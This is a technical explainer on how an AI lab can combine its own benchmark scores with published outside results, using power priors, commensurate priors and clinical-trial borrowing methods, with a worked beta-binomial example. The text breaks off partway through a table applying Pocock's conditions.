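# Combining a lab's own benchmark results with published outside results: power priors, commensurate priors and when to discount

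## The problem of combining an internal score with a published one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for grading the answers. A developer runs a model on the tasks and reports the share it solves as the model's score. Leaderboard companies, university groups, government institutes and rival developers also test the model and publish their results. The developer then has two scores for what looks like the same quantity, its own and a published one, and they often differ by several points. It has to decide how far the published score should move its estimate.

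Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. A new clinical trial usually follows older trials with similar patients and a similar treatment. Ignoring the older trials wastes evidence, but counting their patients as if they belonged to the new trial is risky, so statisticians developed methods that discount the older evidence. AI developers have scarcely used these methods, and no developer is known to have published an evaluation based on a commensurate prior, one of the two main ones. What statisticians have learned about the methods in clinical trials may or may not hold for benchmarks.

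### What a benchmark score estimates

The lab wants to know the *target score*, which is the success rate of this model on this benchmark version under the lab's stated test conditions. An *internal run* is an evaluation the developer carries out itself. An *outside result* is a score that another lab or an independent evaluator has published.

Most of the difficulty comes from differences in benchmark version and test conditions. A model takes a test inside a *harness* (sometimes called a "scaffold"), the software that words the prompts, supplies the tools, sets the limits, allows or forbids retries and grades the result. Using a different harness makes it a different test, even if every task is the same.

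A *benchmark version* is one fixed release of a benchmark's tasks and grading rules. Maintainers repair faulty tasks, drop stale ones and add harder ones, and labs sometimes make versions of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document it published about its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at release, describes two such versions. For CritPt, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements. For ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, it left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden tests, and it lifted the six-hour time limit. Both changes look sensible, but they mean that scores others obtained on the original tasks are for different versions.

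Even with version and harness fixed, one run gives only an estimate of the target. Suppose the model would solve 60% of a much larger pool of similar tasks, and the run uses a sample of 200. The standard error, roughly how far the score typically falls from 60%, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

A lab that reports a score on a coding benchmark means to tell readers something about coding in general, so the choice of tasks is a source of error, and it can be a larger one than the variation between repeated attempts. If the lab wanted only the score on these 200 tasks, that variation would be the only noise, and a few more attempts per task would remove most of it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 tasks from scientific research, Anthropic ran at least ten trials per task and still had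 a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. A given model solved two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. New tasks would reduce the error more than further trials on such tasks, where the model will mostly repeat its earlier results.

### Why a lab would want the outside number

The first reason to combine scores is that the demanding benchmarks of 2026 have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, the engineering benchmark FrontierSWE v2 has 34, and the June release of ArXivMath has 49 problems. An outside evaluator who has tested the model on other tasks of the same kind has information the lab lacks. The outside results that add the most therefore come from tests that differ from the lab's own, and these results are the hardest to trust as evidence about the target score.

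Running benchmarks can also be expensive. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis reports that each task in its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, cost an average of $26.54 and took about 44 minutes. At that rate, one attempt at each of 200 tasks costs about $5,300, and five attempts cost about $26,500. For a single test, that is a negligible sum for a large developer but might matter to a university group, and the total grows with every added model, effort setting and benchmark. Time can matter more than money. On FrontierSWE v2, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task, and the protocol calls for five trials of each.

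The last reason is that an outside evaluator is more independent. A developer chooses its harness, its settings and which results to publish, and it has an interest in how those results look. An outside evaluator may be careless or badly equipped, but it does not share that interest. A lab that has to convince a regulator or its own board may value an outside result for its independence, even when the result adds little precision.

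### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Labs use outside results for different purposes, and the case for a discount is not the same in each.

When both results are for **the same model**, the one whose target score the lab wants, combining them is most natural, and most of what follows covers this case. The outside result can be the more reliable of the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally included a figure with scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. The company replaced it with scores on a semi-private set reported by the ARC Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, and disclosed in the same correction that the training data had included the public test puzzles. A lab in that position has good reason to discount the public-set scores instead of the outside result.

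Scores reported for the same model can also include answers from a different one. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some requests in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and counted the older model's answers in the score. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Each choice is defensible, but they measure different things, so a lab that wants to use one of these scores has to know which matches its own target.

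A release announcement usually has a table comparing the new model with its rivals, and the rivals' scores are often copied from elsewhere. Each copied score is used alone as the estimate for that rival, and readers compare it with the lab's own estimate for the new model. If the rival was tested with a weaker harness, the difference between the two scores includes the full effect of the harness. Discounting the copied score cannot help much, because the lab has no internal run on the rival's model to use instead.

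A lab may already have results for a close relative of the model it is about to release. According to the GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI generally uses that model's safety results in place of separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting in which the same model runs more computation in parallel at answer time. It tested the Pro setting separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. In statistical terms, this is borrowing at close to full weight, with exceptions made by judgement. Differences in versions and harnesses are less of a concern here because the same lab ran both sets of tests. But the model has changed, and agreement on old tests may be a poor guide to new capabilities.

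### The running example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A lab tests its model on version 2 of a benchmark, and the model solves 120 of 200 tasks, or 60%. An outside evaluator has already published a result for the same model on version 1, using a different harness. In that test, the model solved 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. The two versions have 150 unchanged tasks in common, called *anchor tasks*. The other 50 tasks in version 2 are new, and the maintainers dropped the other 350 tasks in version 1.

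Chance alone does not easily explain the 10-point gap. If the two runs were independent samples from the same supply of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4 points, and a gap this wide would occur a little over 1% of the time. So something else probably differs. Version 2 may be harder, the lab's harness may be worse, or both, and the two totals alone are not enough to tell which.

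The totals do not show how the model did on the 150 anchor tasks in the outside run. It could have scored 350 out of 500 by solving any number of them, from none to all. The lab has its own task-by-task record, but it also needs the evaluator's to compare the two runs on the same tasks.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Combining the two results calls for a little probability theory. Write θ for the target score, a number between 0 and 1.

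The *likelihood* measures how well each possible value of θ fits the data. If θ is the chance of solving a task, the likelihood of 120 successes and 80 failures is proportional to θ¹²⁰(1 − θ)⁸⁰. This is highest at θ = 0.6 and falls on both sides. A value of 0.58 fits these results nearly as well as 0.6, while 0.4 fits them very poorly.

The *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what the lab believes about θ before it counts the internal run, and the *posterior* describes what it should believe afterwards. The lab uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ and then rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

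Beta distributions are convenient priors when the data are success counts. The Beta(a, b) density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, which has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the prior by the likelihood only adds the exponents. After s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. Statisticians call this beta-binomial updating, and in practice a and b are running counts of successes and failures. The mean of the distribution is a / (a + b), and the distribution narrows as the two counts grow.

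A lab that wants to start with no opinion can use Beta(1, 1), which gives every value of θ the same density. The internal run's 120 successes and 80 failures update this prior to Beta(121, 81), with a mean of 59.9%. If the lab first counts the outside result in full, its prior is Beta(351, 151), and the internal run updates it to Beta(471, 231). The table gives the results with 95% credible intervals.

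| Data counted | Distribution for θ | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal run only | Beta(121, 81) | 59.9% | 53.1% to 66.5% |
| Outside result only | Beta(351, 151) | 69.9% | 65.8% to 73.9% |
| Both, in full | Beta(471, 231) | 67.1% | 63.6% to 70.5% |

The combined mean is close to an average that weights every task equally. The outside evaluator ran 500 tasks and the lab ran 200, so the outside result dominates an estimate that is supposed to describe the lab's own test conditions. The combined figure of 67.1% is above the upper end of the internal run's 95% interval.

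The interval has also shrunk to about half its former width, which is the more dangerous effect. The narrower interval is a real gain only if the two runs measured the same thing. Otherwise, the lab has become more confident in an estimate of something it did not set out to measure. Part of the narrowing is unjustified either way, because the calculation counts 700 separate tasks when there are only 550. The 150 anchor tasks appear in both runs and are counted twice.

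The weight given to the outside result can change a decision. Suppose the lab has committed to adding safeguards to any model whose target score is above 65%. The probability that this model's score is above 65% is about 7% based on the internal run alone, but about 88% if the 500 outside tasks are also counted in full. The power prior, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, allows any weight between ignoring the outside tasks and counting them in full.

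### What labs do with outside scores now

Labs mostly copy an outside score unchanged, print it next to their own, or leave it out. They rarely assign it a weight.

The best count of copied scores comes from *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Of these reports, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. For eight, the developers reran every model they compared under one setup, as Mistral 7B's developers did with their own evaluation pipeline. Eight included some third-party evaluation. Türkoğlu accepts that copying is sometimes the only option, since a lab cannot always run a rival's model, but asks labs to mark copied scores in their reports. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from how they were tested.

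These counts are small, and I would not draw conclusions from a difference like 22 versus 19. The 40 reports are a random sample from a set of 64 dating from 2020 to 2026, so they describe several years of practice, not just the latest. All 64 come from one software library and have a paper attached, which excludes the least documented models. Language models coded the reports, and a script checked that every quotation was in the source, but no human had checked the models' readings. The two main coders agreed well on these questions, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.73 and 0.88.

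*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audits about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so a lab that wants an outside result for its own model on a particular benchmark will usually find none. The audit draws on a community repository rather than a full census, so the true share is probably somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion.

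When an outside result exists, the conditions of the test are mostly unknown. Reuel and colleagues checked each result for a minimal set of fields needed to rerun the test. These were the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens (units of text) the model may produce. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one field was missing for 96.5% of results, and the plan and the limits were missing for every agent result. On 180 pairs where both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' entries filled none of the basic fields, while the third parties' entries filled 16.6% on average.

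Statisticians call recorded features such as token limit and reasoning effort *covariates*. An outside score can be corrected for differences in these covariates only if their values are known, so missing values rule out many corrections.

The audit gives two rates of disagreement between reporters that seem to contradict each other. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when scores for the same model differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They found disagreements in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), but in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters.

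The two percentages have different denominators. The figure of about one half is a share of the 181 groups, in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. The 7.2% is a share of all pairs with more than one reporting party, which is 1.8% of 49,865, or roughly 900 pairs. The 181 groups cover at most about a fifth of those pairs, and the rest count as pairs without a disagreement because they had no such scores to compare. For a lab with an internal score and an outside score on the same metric, the relevant figure is about one half.

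That figure probably overstates real conflict. The 5-point rule doesn't account for sampling error. In the running example, two runs of 200 and 500 tasks with the same true score of 67% would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five by chance. The software that matched benchmark names across sources was also right only 77.4% of the time in a manual check, so some disagreements may be between different benchmarks.

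Model names cause the same difficulty. The audit lists Llama 3.2's score on the benchmark MMLU-Pro as 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, but "Llama 3.2" refers to a family of models of very different sizes. GPT-5 is a clearer example of disagreement between sources. Three organisations' scores for it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Developers' own reports are also incomplete and inconsistent. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiled 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Lin and Lin corrected the errors of scale and setting they could document, but 38 of the benchmarks still had unresolved differences in how developers had run them. They used statistical methods to put the scores on a common scale, and noted that this does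 not remove differences in tasks, metrics and settings. Excluding the 38 benchmarks slightly improved predictions of held-out rankings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.794 to 0.815. The exclusion also changed the mix of subjects, so the gain is only a hint that the conflicting settings had made predictions worse.

### How system cards footnote borrowed scores

The large developers do tell readers that some figures come from other sources. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and that in some cases it ran the tests itself. A note under the main results table repeats this for competitors' scores, and a dash marks any competitor's score that is missing. This partly provides the marking that Türkoğlu asks for, but because one note covers the whole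 table, readers cannot tell which source each score came from.

The table has Claude Fable 5.1 at 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 37%. Anthropic explains later in the text that it ran its own model in its own agent software, Claude Code, and took the GPT-5.6 Sol score from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The 19-point gap is therefore between two combinations of model and agent software, and doesn't measure the difference between the models alone. It may still be the comparison a customer wants, since customers tend to use each model with its maker's software.

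A case in the same pages is closer to the running example, because the leaderboard also had scores for two older Claude models that Anthropic had itself tested.

| Benchmark and model | Internal run | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
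| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |

Anthropic gives the number of trials for each source, states that both used the Claude Code harness, and judges the differences to be within the noise of its own setup. This is an informal *compatibility check*, a judgement from the data on whether two sources agree well enough to combine. Anthropic then reports its internal figure as the score and prints the published one for reference, without combining them.

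The check is also more lenient than it looks. The standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Both runs used the same tasks, so that part of the error cannot explain a gap between them. A difference of 3.3 points may still be chance, since the leaderboard used only three trials per task, but we can't tell from the published standard error.

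Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that its scores on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, are not comparable with those in earlier cards, which used older versions of the benchmark. On DRACO, which uses a model to grade research reports, the original grader was no longer available, so Anthropic substituted one of its own models. The benchmark's creators had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank, so Anthropic advises readers not to compare its scores directly with the published ones. An outside score with a bias that large could be good evidence about which of two models is better but nearly worthless as evidence about the target score.

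### Four positions

A lab with a score of 120 of 200 from its own tests and 350 of 500 from a public website has four options. It can fix a discount in advance, based on what it knows about the two tests, and count each outside task as a fraction of an internal one. It can base the discount on how closely the two results agree, which statisticians call *dynamic borrowing*. Commensurate priors do this by estimating how close the two true scores are. It can correct the outside result for known differences, such as the harness and the changed tasks, before borrowing from it. Or it can decline to borrow and pay to run the tests again under its own conditions.

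## Setting the discount in advance: the power prior

To fix the discount in advance, a lab compares its own test with the outside one before starting its run, using whatever the outside evaluator has disclosed about version, harness and settings. It then records a weight, a0, between 0 and 1. With a0 = 0.2, five outside tasks count as one internal task.

The best argument for putting the discount on record in advance is that it prevents a lab from seeing its own score and then choosing a discount that gives the decision it wants. In the running example, the choice of discount can move the probability of crossing the 65% safeguards threshold from 7% to 88%. The method is also transparent, because anyone with the two sets of counts and the value of a0 can repeat the calculation or try another value. The lab can also limit the outside result's influence before running the benchmark. At a0 =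 0.2, the 500 outside tasks count as 100 against the lab's own 200, so they get a third of the weight whatever the lab's score.

Drug companies already borrow from earlier trials under rules of this kind. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The main analysis of Rebyota's phase 3 trial included data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026), the draft calls on companies to specify their priors and success criteria in advance. They should also work out beforehand how the design would perform, including how often it would lead to a wrong conclusion.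 *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) counts this among the central requirements.

Applying these rules to benchmarks is an imperfect analogy. A drug company does not know its trial's outcome in advance, but an AI lab may well have tested earlier checkpoints of the model (copies saved during training) on the same benchmark. The lab then has a fair idea of its score when it fixes the discount, so it should record the discount before those tests too.

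### The formula

The method comes from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, who wanted to use old clinical trials and animal studies in the analysis of new ones. Researchers have since applied it in fields as far apart as genetics and economics, as Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, in *The Power Prior*, report. Write D₀ for the outside data. The power prior is

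π(θ | D₀, a0) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a0 × π₀(θ)

Here L(θ | D₀) is the likelihood of the outside data, and π₀(θ) is the initial prior, which describes what the lab believed before it saw either result. With a₀ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the outside data count in full. With a₀ = 0, the likelihood term is 1 everywhere, which leaves only the initial prior. An a₀ between 0 and 1 flattens the likelihood, so values of θ far from the outside score become less implausible.

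When the outside data are counts of successes and failures, the discount multiplies both counts. The outside likelihood is θ³⁵⁰(1 − θ)¹⁵⁰, and raising it to the power 0.2 gives θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰, the likelihood of 70 successes in 100 tasks. With a Beta(c, d) initial prior and an outside result of x successes and y failures, the power prior is Beta(a0·x + c, a0·y + d). *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out this form for clinical trials. The *effective sample size* of the outside data is a0 × n₀, the number of observations they are worth after discounting. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this definition for any fixed discount in *hdbayes*, which describes a software package for these methods.

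The discounted likelihood still peaks at 70%. If the evaluator's harness adds 5 points to every score, the prior is centred 5 points too high for any a0 above zero. A smaller a0 reduces the prior's influence on the final estimate but doesn't correct the bias.

A lab could also get an effective sample size of 100 by choosing 100 of the 500 outside tasks at random and counting them in full. That would waste data, since a score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, against 2 points for all 500. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) proves the general result that discounting a whole data set by the right amount predicts new data better than using any part of it at full weight.

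### The running example at five discounts

Suppose the initial prior is flat, Beta(1, 1), and treat the two runs as independent, which ignores the 150 anchor tasks for now. At a0 = 0.2, the power prior is Beta(71, 31). Adding the lab's 120 successes and 80 failures gives Beta(191, 111).

| a0 | Outside tasks count as | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Chance above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
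| 0 | 0 | Beta(121, 81) | 0.599 | 0.034 | 53.1% to 66.5% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 50 | Beta(156, 96) | 0.619 | 0.031 | 55.8% to 67.8% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 100 | Beta(191, 111) | 0.632 | 0.028 | 57.7% to 68.6% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 250 | Beta(296, 156) | 0.655 | 0.022 | 61.0% to 69.8% | 59% |
| 1 | 500 | Beta(471, 231) | 0.671 | 0.018 | 63.6% to 70.5% | 88% |

With full pooling, the whole interval lies above the lab's measured 60%, and the lab would be almost certain that its score was at least 3 points too low. The interval excludes 60% at any a0 above about 0.38. Above about 0.41, the target score is more likely than not to exceed 65%.

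The lab can also calculate in advance how often it would make the wrong decision. Suppose it will add safeguards whenever the posterior probability that the target score exceeds 65% is more than one half, and the outside result stays at 350 of 500. If the target score is really 60%, the lab adds safeguards needlessly in about 6% of runs with no borrowing, 21% at a0 = 0.2 and 98% at a0 = 1. If the target score is 70%, it wrongly omits them in about 7% of runs with no borrowing, 1% at a0 = 0.2 and almost none at a0 = 1. Borrowing therefore helps only if the outside score is accurate for the target, and at full weight the lab's own run hardly affects the decision.

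### What a discount assumes about the two tests

Chen and Ibrahim (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* that a discount is an assumption about how far apart the two true scores are, as well as an apparent grade for the quality of the outside evidence. In a hierarchical model, each source has its own true score, drawn from a common distribution. Chen and Ibrahim considered normally distributed data from one earlier and one current study, with both true means drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ² and an unknown centre.

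The outside average then misses the target for two reasons. One is sampling error, with variance σ₀²/n₀, where σ₀² is the variance of a single outside observation. The other is the gap between the two true means, which has variance 2τ² because each mean contributes τ². Under the power prior, the lab acts as if there were no gap and the outside average simply had a larger sampling variance, σ₀²/(a0·n₀). The two approaches lead to the same posterior when these variances are equal:

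σ₀²/(a0·n₀) = σ₀²/n₀ + 2τ², which gives a0 = 1 / (1 + 2τ²n₀/σ₀²)

For normal data, a fixed discount corresponds exactly to a fixed between-source variance. The normal approximation is good for benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. For the outside result, σ₀² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and σ₀²/n₀ is 0.00042, so a discount of 0.2 corresponds to a gap between the true scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The standard deviation is about 2 points for a discount of 0.5, about 6 points for 0.1, and zero for 1.

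This is a more useful way to discuss a0, because many engineers would have an opinion on how far a new harness and 50 new tasks can move a score, while few would have one on whether a0 should be 0.1 or 0.3. If they think a typical shift is 5 points in either direction, the formula gives a0 = 0.14, and the 500 outside tasks count as 72. If they think it is 10 points, a0 is 0.04 and the outside tasks count as 20.

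The formula also shows why a lab should fix the between-source variance in advance and calculate a0 from it. A fixed a0 of 0.2 counts 500 outside tasks as 100, but it would count 5,000 as 1,000, which would outweigh a lab's own run of 200. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, warn that a large source can dominate the result even when it conflicts with the new data. If the variance is fixed instead, a0 falls as the outside run grows. With a typical gap of 5 points between sources, the outside result counts as at most 84 tasks, however many the evaluator ran.

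### Ways to choose the number

One way to set the discount is to ask experts. *Quantitative Evidence Synthesis with Power Priors*, a thesis on the method, describes a Delphi procedure, in which a panel gives its opinions anonymously over several rounds. The experts ranked and weighted four earlier studies by quality and relevance, gave their reasons, and could revise their weights after reading the others' comments. A lab could do the same with engineers who know both harnesses, preferably ones with no stake in the score.

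A lab with a long testing history could instead look at earlier models for which it has both an internal and an outside score. Anthropic's four comparisons with public leaderboards used the same tasks and harness, so they give a rough idea of the best case. The root mean square of the gaps was about 2 points. Part of that is chance variation between trials, so the true gaps were probably smaller. For tests this well matched, a discount of 0.5 or more would be reasonable. The running example has a different harness and a different version, and these four comparisons cannot show how much more the score moves when those differ.

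Chen and Ibrahim proposed estimating the variance with a hierarchical model and converting it to a "guide value" for a0. They applied this to a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, borrowing from an earlier AZT trial with 823 patients. The outcome was death or progression to AIDS or a related condition. A negative coefficient means the drug helped.

| a0 | Treatment coefficient | 95% interval |
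|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | −0.80 to 0.70 |
| 0.415 (guide value) | −0.34 | −0.72 to 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.65 to −0.11 |

The interval excludes zero only at full weight, so whether the analysis shows a benefit depends on the discount. Even at the guide value of 0.415, the old trial counts as about 342 patients, nearly twice as many as the new one. Chen and Ibrahim did not fix the guide value in advance, because they fitted the hierarchical model to both trials. Two trials give very little information about the variance between trials, so the prior for that variance probably had a large influence on the guide value.

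Reznik took a more theoretical route and derived the value of a0 that best predicts the new data. The measure is log-loss, which penalises a forecast according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened. For a single success rate, the best value is

a0* = 1 / (1 + 2n₀D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the true scores are 70% and 60%, D is 0.0216, a0* is about 0.04, and the 500 outside tasks should count as 22. If they are 70% and 65%, a0* is about 0.15 and the tasks should count as 75. These values are close to the ones from Chen and Ibrahim's formula for typical gaps of 10 and 5 points. For small gaps the two formulas are nearly the same, with the square of the actual gap in place of its variance.

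The formula's accuracy depends on how well the lab knows D, and D depends on the score the lab is trying to estimate. Reznik argues that a rough estimate of D is enough because the loss changes little near the best discount. For a single success rate, using twice the best discount adds only about 0.15 to the log-loss over the whole run. A rough estimate may be enough for prediction, but it is not enough for a decision with a threshold. In the running example, raising a0 from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability that the score is above 65% from 16% to 59%.

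A lab that can only put an upper limit on the gap can still work out when borrowing would do harm. At a0 = 0.2, borrowing lowers the expected squared error of the lab's estimate if the true gap is below about 7.5 points. That threshold is about 10 points at a0 = 0.1 and about 4 at full weight. A lower a0 gives up some precision when the tests agree, but the lab can misjudge the gap by much more before borrowing makes its estimate worse.

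### Reporting a range of discounts

Statisticians who use power priors seldom rely on a single value of a0. Ibrahim and Chen advised against basing an analysis on one value and recommended trying several, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give it a lot. Alt and colleagues still give much the same advice. *RAndomized Clinical Trial Of NAfamostat Mesylate*, a trial of a drug for COVID-19 pneumonia, used earlier results at full weight, at half weight and not at all. Its scale runs opposite to the one used here, so what it calls "100% discounting" is a0 = 0, where the outside data do not count.

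*Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, an introduction for doctors, suggests that when a change of prior changes the result, the trial may not yet be conclusive. By that standard, the running example is inconclusive on the safeguards question. A table of results under five discounts would present this honestly, but the lab still has to decide, and if it has not named one discount in advance, it can choose whichever one suits it. It is sensible for the lab to commit in advance to one discount for the decision and publish the results under the others beside it.

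### Two tests from AI evaluation

Two papers on AI evaluation have tested the effect of giving earlier results a chosen weight in a new evaluation. Neither combines two runs of the same benchmark on the same model.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated eight models as sets of biased coins, one coin for each of 30 questions. They created an updated version of each model by slightly changing the distribution of its success rates and drawing new rates from it. They aimed to rank the updated models using N trials on each question, with D trials of the original models as the prior. Each old trial counted in full, so D, which ranged from 0 to 16, set the effective sample size.

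Over 50,000 repetitions, the old results improved the ranking when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, they eventually made it worse than using no prior. The updates had changed the true ranking in about 86% of cases, and the old data kept pulling the estimate towards the former order. Hariri and colleagues conclude that such priors should be used with care and leave guidelines on the right number of old trials to future work.

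The simulation is a lenient test of borrowing in one respect, because its updates are about as likely to make a model worse as better, while a real successor is usually better. If every model improves by 10 points, the old results may still rank the models correctly, but each old score will be 10 points too low as an estimate of the new one.

The other test used real results. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered a competition in which a program predicts whether an AI system will answer questions correctly on an unfamiliar benchmark. It predicts after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's graded answers. Their beta prior was centred on the average of public results from other benchmarks and had the weight of two observations, so after 31 answers it has only 2/33, or 6%, of the total weight.

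They tested the method on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, varying the prior's centre and weight. The error below is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), combined over the six stages. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25.

| Centre of the prior | Weight in observations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Public results | 0.5 | 0.2082 |
| Public results | 2 | 0.2003 |
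| Public results | 8 | 0.2094 |
| Public results | 32 | 0.2288 |
| Neutral 0.5 | 2 | 0.1996 |

The public results did no better than a neutral starting point of 0.5, and giving them the weight of 32 observations made the predictions clearly worse. The first finding is weaker than it looks, because for 46 of the 79 pairs the program had too few public results for the system and used a general average instead. In the version submitted to the competition, that average was 0.507, so the two priors were probably almost the same for those pairs. Ergun and colleagues had also used these pairs repeatedly during development, which may make the weight of two they chose look better than it is.

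*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026), a second entry in the competition, reached a similar result by measuring how many graded answers a starting estimate was worth. A system's results on other benchmarks were worth none. An estimate by Claude Opus 5.5, which read the system's name and a few sample questions, was worth about four answers on one set of cases (90% interval 0 to 10) and about eight on another. Results on other benchmarks were more useful for ranking, and among newer systems they put 83% of pairs in the right order. This suggests that outside scores can identify the stronger system without showing how well it will do on a particular test.

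Both competition entries borrow across benchmarks, whereas the lab in the running example would borrow from another run of almost the same benchmark. An outside result for the same model on similar tasks should therefore be worth far more than two observations. Ergun and colleagues' finding that too much weight did more harm than too little still applies. In their results, the error rose by 0.029 from its lowest value at a weight of 32, but by only 0.008 at a weight of 0.5.

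### Nothing in the method supplies the number

The main objection to the power prior is that its formula works with any a0 and gives no reason to prefer one. Chen and Ibrahim, who invented the method, called the choice "one of the most difficult and elusive issues" in using it, and pointed out that the earlier data usually provide little information about what a0 should be. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes this problem as the major criticism of the power prior. Twenty years after Chen and Ibrahim, Reznik still called the choice an open question.

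The link to between-source variance partly solves the problem of choosing a discount. Nobody can observe the right discount directly, but a lab could in principle measure the variance by running the same models under both sets of conditions. The discount is then only as reliable as those measurements. Wang and colleagues judge that fixed discounts suit cases where strong outside evidence supports assuming that the two sources are similar. For benchmarks, that evidence would be a documented match of version, harness and settings, but few published results include enough detail to establish one.

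Another weakness of a fixed discount is that it can't respond to disagreement between the two results. Suppose the lab had solved only 60 of its 200 tasks, or 30%. The 40-point gap from the outside score would almost certainly mean that something was wrong with one of the tests. At a0 = 0.2 the lab would still report a target score of 43%, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 49%, which contains neither measured score. A sensible lab would drop the outside result rather than publish that estimate, but it would then be using the data to set the discount. Most statisticians who work on borrowing have preferred to build that step into the method. Of the 184 Bayesian methods in Wang and colleagues' review, 164 adjust the weight to the observed agreement and 20 fix it in advance. The review counts newly proposed methods, so it doesn't show how often analysts use each kind.

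## Letting the data set the discount: commensurate priors and related methods

A lab that fixes its discount in advance has to guess how much the evaluator's harness and the 50 new tasks change the score. The gap between the lab's result and the published one is evidence of this change, but a fixed discount doesn't use it. Dynamic borrowing uses the gap to set the published result's weight, so the lab borrows heavily when the results agree and very little when they conflict.

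The case for letting the data set the discount is strongest when a serious problem has made the lab's result and the outside result disagree. When the lab's score was 30%, a fixed discount of 0.2 gave an estimate of 43%. A robust mixture prior, described below, would give the outside result almost no weight, and the lab would report 30%.

A lab that uses dynamic borrowing can publish the whole rule before its run, including how the weight will respond to every possible score, so the method doesn't have to give the lab more freedom to choose a convenient answer. *From priors to performance*, a comparison of borrowing methods by Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), notes that analysts can specify some of these priors completely before they see the current data, which is useful in submissions to regulators.

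### Pocock's conditions and his bias term

Much of this work starts from Stuart Pocock's *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (1976). Pocock wanted to add patients from an earlier trial to the control group of a new one, and set six conditions for accepting them. The table applies these conditions, which Pocock wrote for clinical trials, to the AI benchmarks in the running example.

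| Condition for accepting earlier control patients | Running example |
|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined treatment | Met if the evaluator tested the same model at the same settings |
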